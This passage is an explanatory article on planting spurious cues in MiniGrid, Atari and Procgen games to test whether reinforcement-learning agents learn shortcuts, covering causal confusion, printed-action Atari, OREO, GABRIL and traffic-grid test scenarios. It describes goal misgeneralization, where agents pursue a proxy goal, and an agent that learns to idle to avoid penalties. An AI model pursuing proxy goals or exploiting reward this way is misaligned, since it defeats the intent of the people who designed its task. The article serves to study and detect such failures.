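# Planting spurious features in MiniGrid, Atari and Procgen games to test whether agents rely on shortcuts

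## What is a planted spurious feature, and how can a game reveal whether an agent uses it?

A planted spurious feature is a cue that researchers add to a training environment so that it accompanies reward or the correct action without causing either. After training, they break the connection and watch the agent. If its behavior follows the cue rather than the task, the agent has learned a shortcut. Researchers often run these tests in simple video games because they can change a game's images, levels or supply of training episodes while keeping the rest the same. Much of this work uses MiniGrid (a library of small grid worlds), Atari 2600 games, or Procgen (a set of games with levels newly generated by a program).

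### Agents, rewards and kinds of training

An agent is a program that chooses actions in an environment. At each time step it receives an observation (in a game, usually the picture on the screen), selects an action such as "left" or "fire", and receives a numerical reward. One run from start to finish is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives each action a probability based on what the agent observes. Most agents in this literature use a neural network as the policy, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network over many episodes to increase the return.

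In online training, an agent learns from its own live play by trying actions and adjusting to their consequences. In offline reinforcement learning, it must learn a good policy from a fixed dataset of past play, stored as situation, action, reward and next situation. Behavioral cloning uses no reward. It trains a network to predict an expert's action from each observation in recorded play, much as one would train a network to label photographs.

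The difference matters because an agent that can act can also experiment. In their survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out that agents interacting with their environment can sometimes estimate the effects of their own actions directly. They consider spurious correlations especially likely in offline learning and in settings where the agent observes only part of the situation. But if every level an agent enters contains the same coincidence, exploring those levels more thoroughly will not let it distinguish the coincidence from the cause.

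### Spurious features, shortcuts and causal confusion

A spurious feature, or cue, is something the agent can observe that correlates with reward or correct action in training but does not cause it, so the correlation can disappear. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a feature and works only while the correlation lasts.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a toy demonstration without an agent. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have separated them by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes appeared elsewhere. Nothing in the training pictures favored shape,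 the rule a person would have picked. The type of network also mattered, because a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, could not have taken this shortcut.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's parameters can both score well on the training data yet produce different behavior on new data. Which setting training finds depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as the random values its parameters start with.

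Causal confusion is the version of this problem in which a policy treats something that only correlates with good actions or reward as their cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive by behavioral cloning from video that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The rule "brake when the light is on" predicts the recorded braking very well, but it is useless when the network is driving, because the light then comes on only after the network has braked. A network that never saw the dashboard drives better, although it had less information.

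An agent can have the same confusion about reward. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, describe an agent that observes two events, X and Y, every time a reward arrives. Only Y produces the reward, but the agent may credit both. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites earlier work that attributed the problem to covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs between training and use, rather than to causal confusion. The paper treats the problem as unsolved in imitation learning under either explanation.

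### A door that is always blue

Suppose a researcher builds a small grid room with two doors in the far wall. One door leads to a green goal square and the other to an empty closet. The agent sees the whole floor plan from above, including the goal. Stepping onto the goal earns a reward of 1, stepping into the closet earns 0, and either one ends the episode. In every training level, the researcher paints the door to the goal blue and the other door grey. A level is one generated instance of the game, with its own walls, start and goal. The blue door is the upper one in some levels and the lower one in others.

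After enough training, the agent goes through the blue door every time. Either of two rules, "go to the goal square" or "go through the blue door", would produce this behavior. To find out which rule the agent learned, the researcher swaps the door colors so the grey door leads to the goal and the blue door leads to the closet. Another set of levels has two grey doors.

| Rule the agent learned | Success with training colors | Success with colors swapped | Success with both doors grey |
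|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the goal square | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go through the blue door | 100% | 0% | about 50%, if it then picks a door at random |

A real network need not follow either rule so cleanly, and its figures may land somewhere in between. The procedure stays the same whatever the game:

1. Choose a cue that the agent can observe and that has no effect on the task. Door color qualifies, since a grey door opens just as a blue one does.
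2. Tie the cue to reward or to the correct action during training, in all levels or nearly all.
3. Train the agent in the ordinary way, preferably next to a second agent whose training levels lack the tie (here, doors painted at random).
4. Break the tie by swapping, removing or moving the cue, and compare the agent's behavior with what it did while the tie held.

The second agent in step 3 serves as a control. If it also fails when the grey door leads to the goal, those levels are hard for some reason other than the planted link. Step 4 records behavior as well as the score because an agent that freezes in an unfamiliar room would also get 0% in the swapped column. An agent that walks into the closet behind the blue door has failed in a different way. Shah and colleagues make the same distinction between an agent that loses its abilities and one that keeps them but pursues the wrong goal.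 When they flipped the picture upside down for one trained agent, it got stuck near the top of the map, and they did not count that as pursuing any goal.

Comparative psychologists have long had to make the same kind of check. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in color, even though rats have poor color vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odor. The story comes from a colleague's recollection, not a published experiment. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to language-model agents, with text tags as cues and the choice of a software tool as the action.

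An agent's behavior can reveal which of the two rules it follows only on distinguishing levels, where following the cue and pursuing the true goal call for different behavior. The rooms with swapped paint are distinguishing levels, but the training rooms are not. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines the distinction formally by comparing the true goal with a proxy goal, an unintended goal that earns nearly the same reward in training. In its example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by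 more than a chosen amount C. The definition considers only how proxy-optimal policies perform on the true goal, not the reverse, because what matters is whether a level ever penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy.

### Why new levels of the same kind do not help

Researchers usually test a trained network on data they held back from training. When that data comes from the same source as the training data, statisticians call the test independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Such a test detects memorization well, because an agent that has only memorized a hundred rooms will do badly in a new one.

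The blue-door agent does well in room 101 because the right door there is also blue. Geirhos and colleagues point out that if their test pictures of stars and moons keep the old arrangement, scores can't distinguish the shape rule from the location rule. De Haan and colleagues similarly say that in supervised learning generally, a misleading correlate does no harm while training and test data match, because the correlation holds in both.

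A few exceptions hardly change this. Suppose 2% of the training rooms have swapped paint. This share of distinguishing levels is the counterexample rate, α, so α = 0.02. In a test of 500 new rooms from the same generator, about 10 will have swapped paint, so the blue-door rule will score about 98% and the goal rule 100%. Researchers could easily mistake a gap that small for ordinary variation between training runs. In a test of 500 swapped rooms, the blue-door rule scores 0% and the goal rule 100%.

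Gupta and colleagues ran into this problem with a Procgen maze game in which most training episodes had the goal in one fixed corner. They report that if they had evaluated on a similar mix, the reward would have leveled off after 10,000 to 20,000 network updates, and they would have missed how much their agents still differed on mazes with the goal elsewhere. So they tested the two kinds of maze separately.

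Standard benchmarks were not designed to reveal shortcuts. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) measured overfitting in their game CoinRun by the gap between training and test scores. But the coin lay at the far right in both training and test levels, so an agent that had learned to run right rather than seek the coin would have passed. Atari benchmarks usually have no separate test levels. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) observe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that researchers typically train and evaluate agents in identical environments, which masks any reliance on shortcuts.

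### What researchers can change in each platform

MiniGrid is the easiest of the three to alter. Each environment is a flat grid of tiles that are either empty or hold an object such as a wall, a key or the goal. The Farama Foundation's documentation also lists doors and boxes, so the blue-door room would be easy to build. The agent can turn left or right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (to open a door, for instance) or declare itself done. Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Minigrid & Miniworld* that the agent receives a top-down image of all or part of the grid, the direction it is facing and a short written mission. By default, it is rewarded only for completing the mission. The Python code is open, and a researcher can overwrite the short functions that lay out the grid and compute the reward. In one of their own experiments, the layout function was 26 lines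 long. A researcher can also easily introduce a cue by accident. Their sample script starts the agent at a random spot but always puts the goal in the same corner, so an agent trained on it could learn the corner and ignore the goal.

Atari games are far less open. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presents ALE, software that connects learning agents to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. ALE runs the original game code in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The agent receives the screen, 160 by 210 pixels in up to 128 colors, and chooses one of 18 joystick actions. The reward is typically the change in the game's score. ALE is open source, but the games are available only as machine code, without the source code their programmers wrote, so researchers can't repaint a door by editing a file. They can still edit the picture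 on its way from the emulator to the agent, or overwrite parts of the console's 128 bytes of memory while the game runs.

That limit has recently loosened. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 of the games from scratch in open code, so researchers can change the rules, graphics and rewards. In the platform game Kangaroo, for example, they can move the ladders, whose positions the original never stores in memory. The copies are meant to pose the same learning problem as the originals without matching them bit for bit. The developers do not expect an agent trained on one version to transfer directly to the other, so results from the rewritten games are not straightforwardly interchangeable with older ALE results.

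Procgen is closer to MiniGrid in openness and closer to Atari in looks. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) released 16 games with open code, all with 15 possible actions and a color picture of 64 by 64 pixels. The code generates each level's layout, artwork and object positions from a seed, a number that fixes all the random choices. The same seed always yields the same level, and new seeds supply practically endless new ones. In the standard test of generalization, an agent trains on 500 levels and then plays levels from the full range. The code generally places objects at random, with each valid position equally likely, according to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the report on a competition that used the games. A researcher can plant a feature by overriding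 that choice, for example by putting the goal in one corner every time.

### Three ways to plant a feature

The most direct way to plant a spurious feature is to draw a cue into the observation, such as a colored tile, a number, or a symbol in the margin. The rules of the game don't change, and the researcher can show an agent the same situation with and without the cue. This is the simplest option on Atari because it needs no access to the game's code.

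Another way to plant a spurious feature is to fix part of the level layout, for example by always putting a maze's goal at the top right. The cue is then the goal's location. The researcher cannot remove this cue and can only move the goal, which also changes the route to it. Because the test levels then differ from the training levels in more than the cue, a failure is somewhat harder to interpret.

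The remaining method biases which episodes the agent learns from without changing the episodes themselves. An ordinary maze generator sometimes puts the goal at the top right. If a researcher fills a dataset mostly with those mazes, the correlation comes only from their share of the dataset, and the researcher can set the counterexample rate directly by adding or removing mazes with the goal elsewhere. This suits offline reinforcement learning particularly well, since the agent learns only from the dataset.

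Gupta and colleagues planted a feature in each of the three platforms in one study of offline reinforcement learning. In a MiniGrid traffic scene, they added a corner tile that turns yellow whenever the vehicle ahead is stopped. For Procgen's Maze, they built a dataset in which the goal is usually at the top right. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, they displayed the previous action on every frame, a kind of cue that de Haan and colleagues had tried on Atari in 2019.

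## What happens when a misleading cue is drawn on the Atari screen?

The best-studied misleading cue is a small white number that shows the player's previous action, drawn in the lower left corner of the screen. De Haan and colleagues introduced it in 2019, and other groups have since tried it on dozens of games, usually under the name "confounded Atari". In many of these games, the number makes the trained agent play worse, even though extra information ought to help a learner or at worst do nothing.

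### The printed-action design

De Haan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an expert on each of three games: Pong, Enduro and the driving game UpNDown. They recorded the expert's play and made two versions of the recordings, one with the ordinary picture and one with the number added. They used behavioral cloning to train two networks of identical design, one on each version. Each network learned to predict the expert's action from two consecutive frames, without being given the number's location or meaning.

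Finally, each clone played the game itself. The clone that had trained with the number on the screen still saw it, but the number now showed the clone's own last action instead of the expert's. The link between cue and reward therefore breaks as soon as the clone starts playing, whereas in the blue-door example a researcher has to repaint the doors to break it.

### Why copying works on recordings and fails in play

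Game players tend to hold an action for a while. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Pong expert keeps each action for ten frames on average. The expert's action then matches the printed number on about 90% of frames, so the rule "do what the number says" is 90% accurate without any attention to the ball. Now suppose the ball starts to rise:

1. In the recording, the expert switches from "stay" to "up". The number on that frame still shows "stay", so the copying rule gets the frame wrong.
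2. On the next frame the number shows "up", because the expert has just moved up. The copying rule is right again, and it stays right until the expert's next switch.
3. In live play, the ball rises while the number shows "stay", so the clone stays.
4. On the next frame the number still shows "stay", because that is what the clone did. The clone stays again, and the ball goes past.

Missing a switch between actions can lose the agent a point in live play, but in the recording it causes an error on only one frame, because the expert's next action corrects the display.

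Real networks rarely copy the number so completely, but partial copying can mislead researchers even more. Suppose one clone ignores the number and chooses the expert's action on 93% of frames, with its errors scattered. Another copies the number but also correctly predicts half of the expert's switches, which makes it 95% accurate. The second clone scores higher on any set of recordings. When it plays, though, it misses half of the moments when it needs to move, and each miss leads to a screen that was rare in its training data, with the ball far above the paddle and the number still showing "stay".

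In De Haan and colleagues' causal diagram, the previous frame and previous action together influence both the printed number and everything else on the current screen, so the number correlates with the expert's next action without causing it. If someone overwrote the number during play, the expert would carry on as before, but a clone that copies the number would act differently. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy that matches the expert under every such change must rely on the same inputs as the expert.

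### Lower error, lower score

Clones trained on the ordinary picture earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of recorded frames grew. Those trained with the number on the screen needed many more recordings to do equally well, or never did. Both kinds of clone had nearly zero error on recordings held back from training, so the usual check for a badly trained network would not have revealed a problem.

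The most informative result came from Pong, where the clone that saw the number had a lower validation loss (prediction error on the held-back recordings) than the clone that did not, but earned less reward when it played. This rules out the explanation that the number merely cluttered the picture, because clutter would not have improved the predictions.

The Atari experiments had a slightly weak control because the comparison network's images had no extra symbol. A random digit in the corner would have been a closer match. De Haan and colleagues used this kind of control in two simpler tasks without images, where they gave the comparison network random noise in place of the previous action. Both networks therefore had an extra input, but only one of those inputs was informative.

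The printed action is mainly a problem for agents that learn from recordings. An agent that learns by live play sees its own actions, including its mistakes, on the screen throughout training, and copying them earns no reward. De Haan and colleagues found some evidence for this in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using an imitation method that compares its own live attempts with the expert's. Its training curves with and without the previous action did not differ significantly. The method never got above chance on the Atari games, so its results there don't show whether the same is true.

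### Finding the causes by playing

De Haan and colleagues' own remedy gives the clone a limited amount of live play. A separate network first compresses each frame into 30 values (50 for UpNDown), each of which should describe one aspect of the picture. Each value may or may not be a cause of the expert's actions, so with 30 values there are 2³⁰ possible combinations, over a billion. They therefore train a single policy on randomly chosen subsets of the values, with the others blanked out. The policy then plays whole episodes with different subsets, and a linear regression estimates which values are associated with a higher return. The final clone uses only those values.

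On Pong and UpNDown, this clone matched one that read the same kind of compressed picture without the number. On Enduro, it did much better than the confused clone. To see what the method had discarded in Pong, the team replaced the discarded values at random and redrew the frame. The ball and paddles stayed the same, while the printed number changed or became unreadable.

However, the compression itself reduced the reward somewhat. The method also requires live play, which a researcher working on real cars may not have permission to do. Later work tried to remove this requirement.

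### Hiding whole objects during training

Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) extended the design to 27 games in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Their remedy, OREO, changes only the training. A network first learns to describe each patch of the image with one of 512 codes. Patches that look alike, such as the paddles in Pong or the carrots in Gopher, tend to get the same code. While the clone trains, OREO switches off each code with probability 0.5, which hides every patch with that code. The printed number is therefore often missing, so the clone must also learn to predict actions from the other objects.

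Ordinary dropout, a common technique against overfitting, instead blanks out individual units of the network, which can leave enough of an object for the network to recognize. OREO had a higher mean score than dropout on the games with the number.

Park and colleagues trained each clone eight times and averaged its score over 100 episodes each time. The table gives their results for the three games de Haan and colleagues used and for two others. In the last row, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is the score of a human player.

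| Game | Plain clone, normal screen | Plain clone, number shown | OREO, normal screen | OREO, number shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3.7 | 3.2 | 12.5 | 14.2 |
| Enduro | 226.2 | 241.4 | 514.4 | 522.8 |
| UpNDown | 3,782.1 | 4,221.1 | 4,186.8 | 4,577.9 |
| MsPacman | 1,921.9 | 1,432.9 | 2,263.8 | 1,898.4 |
| Hero | 15,100.4 | 11,923.1 | 16,370.3 | 15,219.8 |
| Mean over 27 games | 82.0% | 73.2% | 114.9% | 105.6% |

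The plain clone scored lower with the number on the screen in 18 games, higher in eight, and the same in Freeway. If the number made no difference, scores would fall in 18 or more of the 26 games without a tie about 4% of the time by chance. So the number probably does lower scores in general, but the effect is much smaller and less consistent than the 2019 results suggest. In the three original games, the score hardly changed in Pong and rose in the other two.

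Several differences between the studies might explain this. Park and colleagues' clones saw one frame at a time, which does not show which way anything is moving, so the last action may have carried some useful information. Their recordings came from the late training of a different kind of agent, which may have held its actions for shorter stretches. In Pong, the "normal" clone was also a poor baseline for measuring the effect of an added misleading cue, because it already relied on one, the game's own score display. When Park and colleagues covered the display during training, the clone played better, even after they uncovered it again.

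The table also shows that OREO adds about 33 percentage points to the mean score on the normal screen and about 32 with the number shown. Showing the number lowers the score by 9 points with or without OREO. Park and colleagues take the gain on normal games as a sign that OREO also reduces confusion from cues that nobody planted, and the Pong score display supports this. But the same figures would appear if OREO improved clones in general and did nothing specific to the number.

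They also rebuilt de Haan and colleagues' method, whose public code covered only one of the simpler tasks. On six Atari games, 100 episodes of live play improved the method's scores only slightly. They suspect the cause is the compression step, which has to separate a picture into meaningful parts without labels for those parts.

### Showing the clone where a person looked

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, used human gaze as the source of help instead. They recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and tracked where the players looked. Gaze is useful here because people busy with the game seldom look at a number in the corner.

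From the gaze data they made a mask for each frame, bright where the player looked and dark elsewhere. The mask also includes fainter spots for where the player looked shortly before and after. GABRIL then trains the clone on two errors at once:

L = L_BC + λ L_GP

L_BC is the usual error in predicting the player's action. L_GP is the average squared difference between the gaze mask and a map of where the network's last image-processing layer is most active. The weight λ sets how much the gaze counts, and was 10 in the Atari experiments. L_GP penalizes a clone that responds strongly to the corner, even if the number there helps it predict the action. After training, the clone plays without gaze data.

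| Game | Plain clone, normal screen | Plain clone, number shown | GABRIL, normal screen | GABRIL, number shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 318.7 | 291.0 | 315.3 | 306.8 |
| UpNDown | 5,661.5 | 4,270.2 | 6,258.1 | 4,273.8 |
| Qbert | 8,645.8 | 3,597.1 | 9,305.9 | 5,839.8 |
| DemonAttack | 733.9 | 263.2 | 1,122.7 | 436.7 |
| Freeway | 22.4 | 22.1 | 22.6 | 22.8 |

This time the number lowered the plain clone's score in all 15 games, by between 1% (Freeway) and 64% (DemonAttack), with an average drop of about 30%. The demonstrators here were people, who may hold a joystick direction for longer than a trained network does. That would make the previous action a better predictor of the next one, and the clone more likely to rely on it. Neither group tested this explanation.

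GABRIL improved on plain cloning by an average of 13.0% on the normal screen and 27.1% with the number shown. A remedy aimed at the cue should help more when the cue is causing errors, which fits this pattern. OREO, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues ran on the same recordings, improved on plain cloning by 13.0% on the normal screen and 11.3% with the number shown.

Comparing each clone's scores with and without the number gives a similar result. Averaged over the 15 tabulated games, the plain clone scores about 30% lower when the number is added, the OREO clone about 31% lower and the GABRIL clone about 22% lower. So GABRIL weakens the shortcut without removing it, while OREO mostly produces a better player whose score still drops by about the same proportion as the plain clone's.

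Saran, Short and colleagues (2020) tested an earlier gaze method in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*. It penalized a network for ignoring places where a person had looked but not for attending to other places. When they printed past actions on the screen in 20 games, plain clones lost 47.8% of their score on average, and clones with the gaze penalty lost 34.0%. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that the method hardly helped on their own recordings, with an average gain of 0.8% when the number was shown. This may be because the important step is to discourage attention to the corner, which only GABRIL's penalty does directly.

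GABRIL is limited by its reliance on where the player was looking. A mask can darken a printed number because the number stays in one place. But a network that sees several frames at once can also work out the last action from how the player's car or paddle has moved, and that movement appears exactly where the player was looking. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that their method does not address this kind of copying.

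### The 20-game check

All of these experiments used behavioral cloning. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the printed action would also mislead agents trained with offline reinforcement learning by training them with and without it on 20 Atari games. The effect appeared in only a few games. In Enduro, the printed action consistently slowed learning and lowered the final reward, so they used that game to test whether selecting training examples more cleverly would help.

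Gupta and colleagues trained their agents with conservative Q-learning, which estimates the return from each possible action and lowers the estimates for actions the recorded player did not take. Lowering those estimates resembles cloning and could produce the copying habit. But the agents also learn from reward, which depends on the cars and the road whatever the number shows. This may be why so few games showed the effect, though they do not offer an explanation.

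Choosing Enduro after seeing the results is reasonable for testing a remedy, since the test needs a game where the problem occurs. But this choice limits what the Enduro experiments can show about how common the problem is. They show that a printed action can mislead an offline agent, but across the full set of 20 games, it usually did not.

Choosing the game with the largest drop also tends to exaggerate the effect. Suppose a cue did nothing in any of 20 games, and each comparison had a 5% chance of showing a convincing drop by luck. The chance of at least one such drop would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The Enduro result is more solid, since Gupta and colleagues used nine training runs and saw the drop in both speed and final reward. Still, part of the largest drop among 20 games is probably due to luck. New training runs on the chosen game would give a fairer estimate.

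Enduro was the game that misled offline agents most reliably, but it barely misled the plain clones in the other studies. The clone's score rose by 7% in Park and colleagues' experiments, which is within the variation between their runs, and fell by 9% in Banayeeanzade and colleagues', the second-smallest fall of their 15 games. Whether a cue misleads an agent seems to depend on the combination of game, recordings and learning method, so it is risky to label a game "confounded" based on one study and reuse it in another without checking.

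Gupta and colleagues at least reported that they had looked at 20 games and found little in most of them, which many researchers would have left out. Park and colleagues avoided part of the problem by picking eight games at random when they lacked the resources to run an experiment on all 27.

### Another meaning of "confounded Atari"

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) also tests agents on "confounded Atari games", but its twelve games hide part of the screen instead of adding to it. The shared name can confuse readers searching for more results. The demonstrator sees the whole screen, but the learner gets the demonstrator's recorded play with some areas masked, and later has to play with the same areas masked.

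In this version of Pong, the learner can't see the opponent. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball toward the center only when the opponent is stuck in a corner and can't return it. Center shots therefore look better in the recordings than they are, and the learner can't see that they worked because of where the opponent was.

Both designs involve a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate. In the printed-action games, the common cause is the previous moment of play, which affects both the printed number and the expert's next action. In the masked games, it is the opponent's position, which affects both the demonstrator's action and its result. The two designs are very different in practice, because the printed number gives the learner extra information that it should ignore, while the mask hides information that it needs.

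Li and colleagues' method assumes the worst possible outcome for any action the demonstrator did not take. It scored 21.0 in masked Pong, the highest possible score, while a standard agent trained on the same recordings scored −20.8. These scores don't measure whether an agent copies an action printed on the screen, so they aren't comparable with results for OREO or GABRIL.

### Decoration that changes from level to level

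The printed action keeps its meaning throughout. Researchers can also draw a cue whose meaning changes with the level, and this kind can catch agents that learn by live play. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the underlying game fixed, with the same rules and rewards everywhere, and change only how the game looks. They write the agent's observation as

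φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here s is the true state of the game, including the positions of all the objects. The function f draws the parts that look the same in every level, such as the player and the monsters. The function g_θ draws the decoration, and θ is the settings that differ between levels. The function h combines the two into one picture, in the simplest case by putting them side by side.

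The decoration depends on s, so it carries information about the game. Within one level, an agent can play well by reading the decoration alone. In the next level, the decoration encodes the same information differently.

For example, suppose the state is a single number s and the best action is to output s. The agent observes two numbers. The first is always s, and the second is 2s in level A and −s in level B. An agent that trains only on level A can output the first number, half of the second, or a mixture of these, and each rule works perfectly in that level. In level B, half of the second number is −s/2, which has the wrong sign. Training on both levels would rule out that shortcut, but with enough decorative inputs an agent can find rules that fit every training level and still fail on new ones.

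Song and colleagues measure the effect of the decoration by the generalization gap, which is the average return on the training levels minus the average return over all possible levels. The rules are the same in every level, so a gap can't come from new levels being harder to play. In a linear version of the problem, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of decorative inputs. That version had 100 inputs from the game and, by default, 1,000 from the decoration.

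The motivating case is Sonic the Hedgehog, a Sega game rather than an Atari one. The agent was rewarded for moving forward and trained on 47 levels until its reward reached about 5,000. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output, picked out the score and timer display in the top left corner. Sonic's levels play out the same way each time, so the timer is a good guide to how far the agent has come and what it should do next.

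Song and colleagues then trained an agent that could see only this display, not Sonic, the ground or any enemies. It still reached 5,000. This shows that the display contains enough information to do well in training, but it doesn't show that an agent that sees the whole screen relies on the display.

To find that out, they covered the display with a black rectangle during training and tested the agents on 11 new levels. Mean test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, or about 10% on average. Training runs typically differed by about 40, so the gains are probably real, but they are modest. The saliency maps had also highlighted clouds and background textures, which move backward as Sonic runs forward, and the black rectangle left all of those in view.

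Song and colleagues also tested how easily different networks memorize decoration. They removed f, the useful half of the picture, so that an agent could succeed only by learning each training level's code separately. In a simple control task, the smallest of three image-processing networks, with 600,000 adjustable parameters, could memorize 30 levels but not 50. A slightly larger one could memorize two but not five. The largest, with 823,000 parameters, could not memorize even two. It also performed best of the three on new levels when f was included.

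## How do test scenarios show which cue a MiniGrid agent obeys?

A drop in an Atari score can show that an added cue did harm, but not exactly what rule the agent follows. In MiniGrid, a researcher can place every object by hand and build test episodes in which different rules lead to different actions. Gupta and colleagues did this in Traffic-World, their grid with the yellow corner tile. They adapted it from a traffic grid that Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, a workshop paper about agents that learn by live play.

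### The traffic grid and its tile

The agent, a red triangle, starts at the left end of a row. Other vehicles, drawn as blue circles, start at random places ahead of it. The agent has to pass a traffic light and reach a green goal square on the right.

The tile in the top left corner is yellow whenever the leading vehicle (the one in front of the agent) is stopped or blocked, and grey otherwise. It imitates brake lights and has no effect on the traffic. "Stop on yellow, go on grey" usually works as a driving rule, but it can fail in two ways. The leading vehicle may have stopped several squares ahead, which leaves the agent room to move up. Or the agent may reach a red light with nothing blocking it, so the tile is grey when the agent should stop.

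### What the 7,000 episodes contain

Gupta and colleagues recorded their dataset from an agent trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method for learning by live play. They had to give this agent extra rewards to draw it toward the goal. Without them, it learned to stay in place and toggle until the episode ended, because that avoided the penalties it would otherwise receive before finding the goal.

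They also made the light less likely to turn red as the agent came closer to it. The dataset therefore contains:

- mostly episodes in which the light stays green throughout;
- some in which the light is red while the agent waits behind the leading vehicle;
- only a couple in which the light turns red with the agent at the front of the queue.

An agent behind a stopped vehicle has to wait whatever color the light is, so the light determines the right action only in the rare episodes where the agent is at the front.

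Obeying the tile is optimal for 98% of the data points, each of which is one step of an episode. Episodes last roughly 20 to 30 steps, so the dataset has about 140,000 to 210,000 data points, and obeying the tile is suboptimal for about 2,800 to 4,200 of them.

The counterexample rate α can be higher than this 2% of steps because α counts whole episodes, and a single misleading step makes an episode distinguishing. If the misleading steps filled entire episodes, α would be 2%, but if each fell in a different 25-step episode, α would be about 50%.

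The misleading steps also provide different evidence. Gupta and colleagues describe one group in which the tile is yellow but the recorded agent moves forward to close a gap. These steps are evidence against stopping on yellow, but not about stopping at a red light when the tile is grey. If "a couple" of front-of-queue episodes means two or three, they can provide fewer than a hundred steps in total, so evidence about the light is far scarcer than the 2% suggests.

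### Four scenarios, three hypothetical agents

Gupta and colleagues tested their agents on four fixed scenarios. The first three cover rare cases and the last covers the common one:

1. The road is clear, the light is green and the tile flashes yellow.
2. The road is clear, the light is red and the tile does not turn yellow.
3. The agent starts behind traffic, and the light turns red for a few steps when the agent reaches it. The tile follows the leading vehicle as usual.
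4. The agent starts behind traffic, and the light is always green.

The table shows what three hypothetical agents would do: one that obeys the light, one that obeys the tile, and one that copies the vehicle ahead. All three avoid driving into other vehicles. The copying agent drives on when it has no vehicle to copy. In scenario 3, the leading vehicle keeps moving after it passes the light.

| Scenario | Obeys the light | Obeys the tile | Copies the vehicle | Which agents it separates |
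|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear road, green light, yellow tile | Drives on (right) | Waits (wrong) | Drives on (right) | The tile agent from the other two |
| 2. Clear road, red light, grey tile | Stops (right) | Runs the light (wrong) | Runs the light (wrong) | The light agent from the other two |
| 3. Traffic, light turns red on arrival | Stops (right) | Runs the light (wrong) | Runs the light (wrong) | The light agent from the other two |
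| 4. Traffic, light always green | Reaches the goal (right) | Reaches the goal (right) | Reaches the goal (right) | None |

Scenarios 1 and 2 are enough to tell these three agents apart. The light agent passes both, the tile agent fails both, and the copying agent passes only scenario 1. Scenario 4 is still useful for checking that an agent can drive at all.

The copying agent's results depend on what it does when it has no vehicle to copy. If it waited rather than drove, it would fail scenario 1 and stop at the red light in scenario 2 for the wrong reason. A cruder agent that drives whenever the next square is free, ignoring lights, tiles and other vehicles' actions, would get the same results as the copying agent in all four rows. So these scenarios can show that an agent ignores the light, but not that it copies vehicles.

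### A vehicle that runs the red light

A better test for copying has a vehicle in view that does the wrong thing. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) ran this test in a similar MiniGrid traffic task in *ReCCoVER*. Instead of a picture, their agent receives a list of features, including the color of the light and the current action of the only other vehicle. It loses 1 point per step and 10 for crashing or running a red light, either of which ends the episode. It gains 10 for crossing the light correctly and 10 for reaching the goal.

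To produce a confused policy, they randomized the light's color during training, which left the other vehicle's action as the only guide to when to cross. They then searched for critical states, meaning states that the policy values more highly than any state it can reach in one step. They found two, one at the traffic light and one a step away from the goal. For each state, they generated an average of 14 altered versions by forcing a feature to take an unusual value, and let the policy act for one step in each.

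When the vehicle ahead drove through a red light, the confused policy failed by following it. A comparison policy, trained without access to the other vehicle's action, stopped. This policy serves as a control because forcing a feature to a new value can create a state that no agent could handle.

Because Gajcin and Dusparic built the confusion in, their result shows that the test can detect copying, but not how often ordinary training produces it. They then trained a corrected policy, and the test found no confusion in it. For that policy, they randomized the other vehicle's action whenever the agent was at a red light and also let that vehicle sometimes break the traffic rules during training, so either change alone might have been enough.

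Traffic-World could borrow the idea. With a vehicle in view and a free square in front of the agent, a researcher could set the light, the vehicle and the tile independently, so that one cue at a time disagrees with the other two:

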